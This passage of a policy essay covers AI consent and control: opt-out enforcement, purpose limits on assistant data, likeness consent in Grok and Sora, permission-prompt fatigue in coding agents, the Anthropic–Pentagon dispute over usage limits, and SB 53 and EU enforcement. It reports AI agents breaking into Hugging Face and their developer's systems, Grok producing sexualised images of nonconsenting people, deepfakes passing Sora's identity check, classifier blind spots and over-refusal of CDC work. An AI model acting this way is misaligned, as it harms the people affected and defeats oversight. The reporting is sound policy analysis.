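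Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* describes a study of 40 online retailers. The study avoided the dispute over cookies by checking which advertisements visitors later saw. Twelve of the retailers appeared to target shoppers with advertisements on other websites despite the opt-out signal.

Regulators have pursued such failures one company at a time. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million in 2022 in a case partly over ignored GPC signals. Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* reported a $2.75 million settlement with Disney over gaps in the opt-outs on its streaming services. In November 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) fined Hertz $1.55 million for failing to process opt-out signals, among other violations. Hertz must also test its opt-outs every quarter on different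 browsers and devices, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency also ordered Filson, a clothing retailer, to stop selling data from visitors' devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it could certify compliance.

In another case that month, the vehicle maker Polaris gave visitors a "Decline All" button. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, reports that investigators saw a Meta tracking pixel fire when they pressed it. Pressing the button was a clear refusal, but the button was not connected to the software that sent the data.

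On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed requiring businesses to honour an opt-out signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), if a person once allowed a site to sell their data but their browser now sends an opt-out signal, the business would have to follow the signal, though it could tell the person about the conflict.

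### Keeping personal data to its purpose

An AI assistant makes consent to data use harder to respect because it can combine everything it holds. Suppose a user gives an assistant their medical letters so that it can arrange appointments, and later connects it to their work files. The user has not agreed to let it mention a back operation in an email to their manager, but a promise to use the letters "to assist the user" would not clearly rule that out.

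Hahn and Alva (2026) argue in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that AI companies should build purpose limits into their services instead of leaving them in contracts and privacy notices. These limits would restrict which tools an agent can call, which datasets and memories it can use, and whether data can move from one context to another. Three measures would put many of these limits in place for the medical letters.

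- **Separate stores.** The company keeps medical and work documents in different databases with different credentials. The process that handles work requests has no key to the medical database, so the model cannot retrieve a letter however it interprets the request.
- **Restricted retrieval.** Before an assistant answers, search software usually finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. That software should remove documents outside the current purpose first. If the company instead tells the model to ignore medical letters, the model has already received them and may use them anyway.
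- **Retention limits.** Each document carries an expiry date, and an automatic process deletes it when the date arrives. The process must also reach backups, search indexes and any notes that the assistant has made from the document.

The notes an assistant saves to memory are easy to overlook. If it writes "recovering from surgery until May" into a general memory, the information has left the medical database, even though the letter it came from is still there. The note needs the same purpose label and expiry date as its source. Someone still has to label the data and requests correctly, because no monitor can work out a purpose from the steps a program takes.

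Training a model on personal data almost entirely removes the boundaries people set when they consented to its use. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Muehlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier, gives the example of patients who agree to the use of their data in clinical research. A company could reuse a model trained on that data to score insurance applicants. Even if the company never touches the original records again, it is using what the model learned from them for a purpose the patients did not agree to. The paper therefore proposes applying purpose limitation to trained models as well as to data.

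Hahn and Alva also want users to see what happened to their data. They suggest memory dashboards where people can edit or delete what an assistant remembers, and "permission receipts" listing the data an agent accessed for a task. They argue from principle and from what regulators have demanded, and report no tests of these designs. They hope that AI companies will find privacy profitable in a way that online advertisers did not. This is plausible when privacy protections persuade users to connect medical records they would otherwise withhold. But an assistant also becomes more useful when it can draw on more data, which gives its developer a reason to restrict its access less.

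### Whose likeness, and who agreed

When an AI product uses someone's likeness, the person whose consent matters is often not the user. A user who accepts the provider's terms and uploads someone else's photograph cannot consent on that person's behalf. The provider can forbid the user to misuse the photograph, or it can refuse to generate an image until the person depicted has given permission.

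xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, relied heavily on the first approach. Its usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok often posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

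On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images by replying to Grok. This reduced the number of people who could make the images, but did not require the consent of the people shown in them. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even at a subscriber's request. It also said it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

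Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. The new control had largely stopped the public account from producing sexualised images, but it did not cover the separate chatbot. The chatbot returned such images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month, although some prompts stated that the person in the photograph had not consented. A payment check has the same weakness if an agent can avoid it by using a web browser. The reporters' prompts were too few, and too deliberately chosen, to estimate how Grok responded to ordinary users.

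OpenAI chose the opposite default for Sora, a video app it launched in September 2025. Sora was supposed to refuse to depict a living person who had not created a "cameo". To create one, people recorded themselves speaking a series of numbers and turning their heads, which was meant to prove they were present and not holding up a photograph. They then chose who could use their likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could later withdraw permission and delete videos that other people had made with their likeness.

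The check could still mistake an impostor for the person. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said that within a day of the launch it had passed Sora's identity check as several well-known people, using deepfakes based on public footage. It did not show how often the check failed. Accepting an impostor would be worse than an ordinary failure, because OpenAI would then have a false record of the victim's consent.

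Someone who let everyone use their Sora cameo had not necessarily agreed to appear in political propaganda, so in October 2025 OpenAI let users write restrictions on how they could appear. Sora had not required consent for historical figures, who cannot record a cameo. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped such depictions at his estate's request and allowed representatives of other recently deceased figures to opt out. The actor Bryan Cranston complained that his voice and likeness had appeared without his permission, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards.

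A check before generation protects a person who has never heard of the product better than a policy does. But it also blocks some legitimate uses, such as satire of a politician who would never consent. It also relies on a classifier to recognise that an image shows a real person, and the classifier can be wrong.

### What an agent may do in someone's name

Agents need permission to act as well as permission to use data. A user can authorize actions in advance through scoped permissions, which limit an agent's credentials to those actions. For example, an agent that books restaurants might receive a token that expires at midnight and lets it only read Friday's calendar and pay deposits of up to €20.

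Scopes work badly when the user cannot predict what a task will require. Many agents therefore ask for approval as they go, with prompts such as "Run this command?" Hahn and Alva recommend such confirmations before an agent sends a message or discloses information. Approval given this way can be more specific than a general permission, but only if the user reads the prompt.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Careful users could have approved that many, because most of the proposed actions were probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which the user should refuse ten, and the user approves 93% and refuses 70. A user who reads every prompt could catch all ten bad requests, while one who refuses 70 at random without reading would catch 0.7 on average. To distinguish the two users, a researcher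 would need to know which requests deserved refusal.

Research on older kinds of software warnings suggests that attention to them fades. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing a phone app. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) found that participants heeded permission warnings less over three weeks. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. A coding agent can produce more permission prompts in an afternoon than those participants saw in a week.

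Experienced users of Claude Code are also more likely to let the agent run without asking permission for each action. Anthropic found in February 2026 that newcomers did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to supervise the work as a whole and step in when something looked wrong. That can be sensible for code that is easy to restore, but interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

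Developers can instead reduce how often an agent asks for permission. Anthropic said that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which confines it to chosen files and network addresses, cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent doesn't need to ask inside those limits. Anthropic also introduced a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. A user who turns this mode on consents to the classifier's judgement without consenting to each action it approves.

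### When a click still counts as consent

The conditions for consent in European data protection law can be used to assess an approval prompt, even where that law does not strictly apply. The prompt should name the action, the data and the recipient. "Send your March payslip to this letting agent?" does this, whereas "Allow the agent to continue?" does not. Users who refuse should still be able to finish the task some other way. Permission for one message should not cover every later message, and the prompt must come before any irreversible step. In its guidance on consent, the European Data Protection Board also describes click fatigue, in which people face so many requests that they stop reading them. The Board expects the organisation asking for consent to find a remedy.

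The user's consent also doesn't cover everyone an agent affects. If someone lets an agent read their inbox, it reads messages from friends, patients or clients who were never asked. A prompt could meet every condition above for the user and still give those people no choice.

Some critics doubt that better prompts would solve the problem. A company can keep a complete record of a click, including the wording shown and the time, even when the user made no real decision. Privacy technology can be used in a similar way. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, argue that privacy-preserving techniques, defended as compliance with data protection law, have enabled companies to extract more data and new kinds of data. On this view, Polaris's broken button is the easier case because investigators could see that it did not work, whereas there is no such evidence when people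 press a working button only to dismiss a banner.

Consent arguably fails mainly when designers ask for it too often and rely on it for too much. Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets a person decide once, at leisure, and the browser then sends that choice to every site. For AI agents, scoped permissions and separate data stores could similarly enforce a few standing choices, with prompts only for actions that are unusual, costly or hard to reverse. A developer could test whether users still read the prompts by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that any attentive user would refuse, and counting the refusals.

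This reply means that a person does not consent separately to everything a system does. Someone must decide which actions are ordinary enough to take without asking, and at present that is usually the company that sells the agent.

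## Who controls the limit: the dispute over military use

The company that sells an AI system usually decides what its customers may do with it, and few customers are large enough to object. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is large enough, and in early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop two prohibitions on the use of its model Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from federal work, and two federal courts reached opposite results within a month.

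### A ban that existed only on paper

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The commercial version of Claude has safety training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov had only some of these protections. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

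The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always included the two prohibitions. Lin found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. If an officer had asked it to sort through Americans' private messages, the only obstacles would have been the officer's respect for the contract and any tendency to refuse that the model had kept from its training.

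A provider in this position learns of a breach only if someone tells it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's part in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Asking a contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic could check whether its prohibition was being followed, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, still cited the episode as grounds for distrust.

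The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. The agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but commercial safeguards tend to flag such questions. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The technical limits had unintentionally blocked a legitimate customer, while Anthropic had no technical mechanism to enforce its two most important prohibitions.

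### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He defended the prohibition on surveillance by arguing that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

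The Pentagon writes some of the rules that determine what it may do. Its policy on autonomous weapons, for instance, is a departmental directive, which it can revise without asking Congress. A supplier that accepts the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful uses" therefore accepts a limit that the Pentagon can partly change.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because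 the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

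### What OpenAI put behind its prohibitions

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms and includes excerpts from the contract. OpenAI listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also criticised developers that rely mainly on usage policies in national security work. Lin's findings suggest that Anthropic did rely mainly on such policies for Claude Gov.

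| | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Bans two uses, even where the law would allow them | Allows "all lawful purposes", with limits that refer mostly to existing law and policy |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach after deployment | Only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| What the company can see | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores | Whatever its classifiers and security-cleared staff detect |
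| What the company can do | Object, or end the contract | Update its classifiers, object, or end the contract |

OpenAI argued that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need "edge" deployment, meaning a model that runs on the weapon. This is true of a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link. But a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model on a distant server. The model could also rank targets for an officer who approves each one as habitually as programmers approve a coding agent's requests. And a cloud model could write control software that a weapon later runs without any connection to OpenAI. Cloud hosting therefore prevents only weapons that must carry the model onboard, and any limit on the other uses has to come from the contract.

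The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon cannot widen its permission by loosening its own rules. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive, 25 January 2023, but not for the "Department policy" mentioned in the clause on human control. A government lawyer could argue that the clause means whatever policy is in force at the time.

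Surveillance would be harder for OpenAI's classifiers to recognise than instructions for a bomb, which are dangerous whoever reads them. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 300 messages and list everyone who attended a meeting. The request is the same whether the senders live in Ohio or abroad, and if the analyst has replaced names with numbers, the text may not show where the senders live. Whether the request is forbidden surveillance depends on whose messages they are, how the government got them and what it will do with the list.

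Surveillance of a whole population is also hard to detect because it can consist of many requests that each look harmless. OpenAI could try to detect a pattern across them, but it would still need the Pentagon to tell it where the data came from. It could also set its classifiers to block anything that resembles surveillance, but they would then block a lot of foreign intelligence work that the contract allows.

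After criticism of the first version, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on 2 March. It forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance with personal data bought from commercial sources. The clause on purchased data matters because agencies can buy location records and other data that they might need a warrant to demand. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

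The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. American agencies that monitor foreigners abroad also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the government calls this collection incidental. An analyst who searches the collected messages for a foreign suspect may learn a lot about Americans without intending to, and a ban on intentional surveillance does not cover this. Amodei had raised almost the same problem in his emails to the Pentagon, warning that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A classifier also cannot observe intention, so OpenAI would have to infer it from the requests or accept the Pentagon's explanation. And the clause does not protect foreign visitors to the United States, since "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents.

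OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon is respecting the prohibitions. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement because at least one party other than the customer can check, but nobody outside the two parties can. OpenAI's cleared engineers could report a suspicious pattern to their managers, though secrecy law would stop them from describing classified work to the public. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. But it has seen the government try to bar a competitor from federal business, which would give it a strong reason to resolve doubtful cases in the Pentagon's favor.

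In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". OpenAI had just won a contract as Anthropic lost one, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. OpenAI's safeguards could catch crude or careless violations, which Claude Gov's could not, but they offer much less protection against a deliberate programme run by people who know what the classifiers detect. OpenAI opposed the government's action against Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

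### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress had assigned review under one of the laws exclusively to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

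| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
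| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin read the statute before her as a law against hidden attacks, which are unlike an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the government produced nothing to contradict it. By the summer the government's lawyers had stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before use and decides when to install it.

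Lin also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own warning. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to military contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

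Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, used the broader definition in the 2018 act. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, that definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch, Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". He worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

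Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the statute lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

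The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted, but not about what either law means, since the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute in her case. Lin's ruling lifted the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

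Katsas's reasoning could apply to every major developer, not just Anthropic. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and on his reading a developer's good motives would not exempt such training from the statute. OpenAI's agreement would seem more vulnerable to the law than Anthropic's was, since OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. Whether the government applies the law to OpenAI depends largely on whether they stay on good terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

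On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

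### Enforcement as a veto

Hegseth and Michael both accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto" over military operations. The complaint has some merit, because a provider that can stop a customer from doing something decides what happens in every doubtful case. Without that power, a prohibition lasts only as long as the customer chooses to respect it. A company therefore cannot promise the public that its model will never conduct mass surveillance while also promising the Pentagon never to interfere with an operation.

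Hegseth applied the point to the wrong supplier, however. Anthropic's contract gave it a right to object, but it could not block anything on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and kept "full discretion" over its safeguards, which gives it more practical power to interrupt an operation. The Pentagon may have cared more about which company acknowledged its authority than about which one could interrupt an operation. It may also have trusted OpenAI to use that power sparingly.

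How much a limit resembles a veto depends partly on whether the provider can change it after the customer has started relying on it. A buyer can test a car's speed governor, and the manufacturer cannot change the setting halfway through a journey. A finished version of Claude Gov was similar, because the Pentagon could find out what the model refused before relying on it. A classifier that the provider can update overnight is more like a governor that the manufacturer can adjust by remote control. Katsas's reply about amber makes this difference smaller but does not remove it. The Pentagon does need new versions, but it can test each one and keep the old one if the new one refuses too much.

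It also matters who can grant exceptions. Virginia's speed limiter lets the driver use the emergency override. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had reason to object, because a commander with only minutes to act would have had to call Anthropic first.

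### Who should decide

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but nobody elected Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Armed forces buy from many suppliers and could hardly plan an operation if each enforced its own view of acceptable warfare. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but said Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

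That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easier. It does not explain why a company that declined the terms should also lose unrelated customers. The accountability argument is also weakest for secret programmes, because voters cannot judge surveillance they don't know about.

Anthropic's case was strongest on autonomous weapons. A developer that has tested a model knows how it fails, and manufacturers routinely refuse to approve their products for uses they consider unsafe. This argument should no longer apply if the model becomes reliable enough, and the two sides could test this together. The objection to surveillance, by contrast, concerns what the law should forbid, and training a language model gives a company no special authority on that question. Anthropic can still refuse to take part, as any business can. But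 the fewer developers have comparable models, the more one company's refusal works like a public rule that nobody voted for. Companies also change their minds, as Anthropic did about pausing development.

Legislation would resolve much of this dispute. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the ban would cover the Pentagon whichever model it used. A supplier's refusal protects nobody if, as Hegseth told Amodei, the department has many other vendors to choose from. A statute would also relieve companies of a decision they are badly placed to make, and courts could interpret it in public. But Congress moves slowly, and people under secret surveillance seldom learn enough to sue. Like Claude Gov's contract, a statute alone would also contain nothing to prevent a breach. Congress could add a mechanism and decide who controls it. For instance, it could let commanders override a block if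 an independent inspector receives a record each time. Neither company's contract contains anything like this, as far as public accounts show.

### Limits that leave no room to disobey

Two legal scholars had worried about such mechanisms long before the dispute. Roger Brownsword, a British legal philosopher, uses the term "technological management" for designing products and places so that people cannot do what is forbidden. Ordinary rules set out what people ought to do, and people can obey them out of conviction or fear, or break them and answer for it. Technological management replaces these choices with limits on what people can do. Brownsword fears that a community governed this way would gradually lose the practice of doing right for its own sake and the possibility of conscientious disobedience.

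Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, is more concerned with legal protection. People can argue about what a written law means, and a person accused of breaking it can ask a court to adopt a different reading. Software applies one reading immediately. She does not oppose building legal rules into technology, but she thinks the result deserves to be called law only if a democratic process has approved the rule and people can contest its application in court. On her account, a company's classifier would fail the first condition even if its threshold were sensible.

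The CDC's experience illustrates Hildebrandt's point. Claude could not assess whether a public health agency deserved an exception, so the agency had to appeal to people. It succeeded because it was a government customer whose complaint Anthropic was eager to resolve, an advantage most blocked users lack.

These concerns are somewhat weaker when the limit applies to a government official. Brownsword wants to preserve the moral freedom of citizens, and constitutions deliberately restrict the freedom of officials in order to protect citizens. Automation also removes people's chances to refuse. A mass surveillance programme once needed thousands of analysts, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist, and a soldier can refuse an unlawful order to fire. A model without limits would do their work without objecting. A trained refusal is a crude replacement for their judgement, because it reflects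 the developer's choices instead of anyone's conscience, but removing it would not restore the human judgement that automation replaced.

An appeal is also more useful if it can come in time. A court can refund a wrongful fine or order a company to unblock a researcher, but it cannot undo a mistaken killing. Prevention is therefore easier to justify for autonomous weapons than for speeding. The risk of death also makes a wrongful block more serious, since a hostage could die if a model refuses to help locate them.

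## Law, audits and proof that a limit is in force

Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI's limits work on the Pentagon's systems, and the same is largely true of most AI commitments. A legislature can turn a commitment into a legal duty, and an independent auditor can inspect the systems behind it. Computers can also produce signed evidence of what software they are running.

### A framework the company must follow

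California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that ignored its own framework used to risk little more than its reputation, but the state's Attorney General can now sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

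| Duty of a large developer | Who sees the result |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework, and explain any material change within 30 days | The public, apart from redactions |
| Publish a report with each new model, including any part outside evaluators played | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
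| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | The same office; from 2027 the public gets anonymised totals once a year |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Anyone who can compare the statement with the facts |

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, such as testing and the security of model weights, but the company chooses the approach and can later weaken it if it publishes its reasons. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

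Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), an earlier draft required independent audits. The enacted version only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

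That second change mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Another kind covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

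OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could defeat a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would not cover an attack only on the developer's own systems, which the agents also attacked.

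Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, and that OpenAI denied this. The watchdog could publicise its complaint but not take it to court. Employees who work on these risks have somewhat more power, because the act forbids developers to punish them for reporting violations to the state. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so California could not use it to rewrite an agreement with the Pentagon.

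### Europe's stronger powers

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

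All these providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

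In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that connects these duties to companies' own frameworks. Signing is voluntary. A developer that accepts the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it, send the AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. The Office can then judge the developer largely by whether it follows the code. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the act but must show compliance in other ways. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

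The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about the summer's break-ins insufficient. A request for information is not a finding that either company broke the law.

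Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers those break-ins. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to an analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. One counterargument is that the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But a model that its developer never intends to sell would still be a difficult case.

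The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office will depend partly on outsiders for information. It has opened one channel for public complaints and another for confidential tips from people who work with AI providers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### When a broken promise is deception

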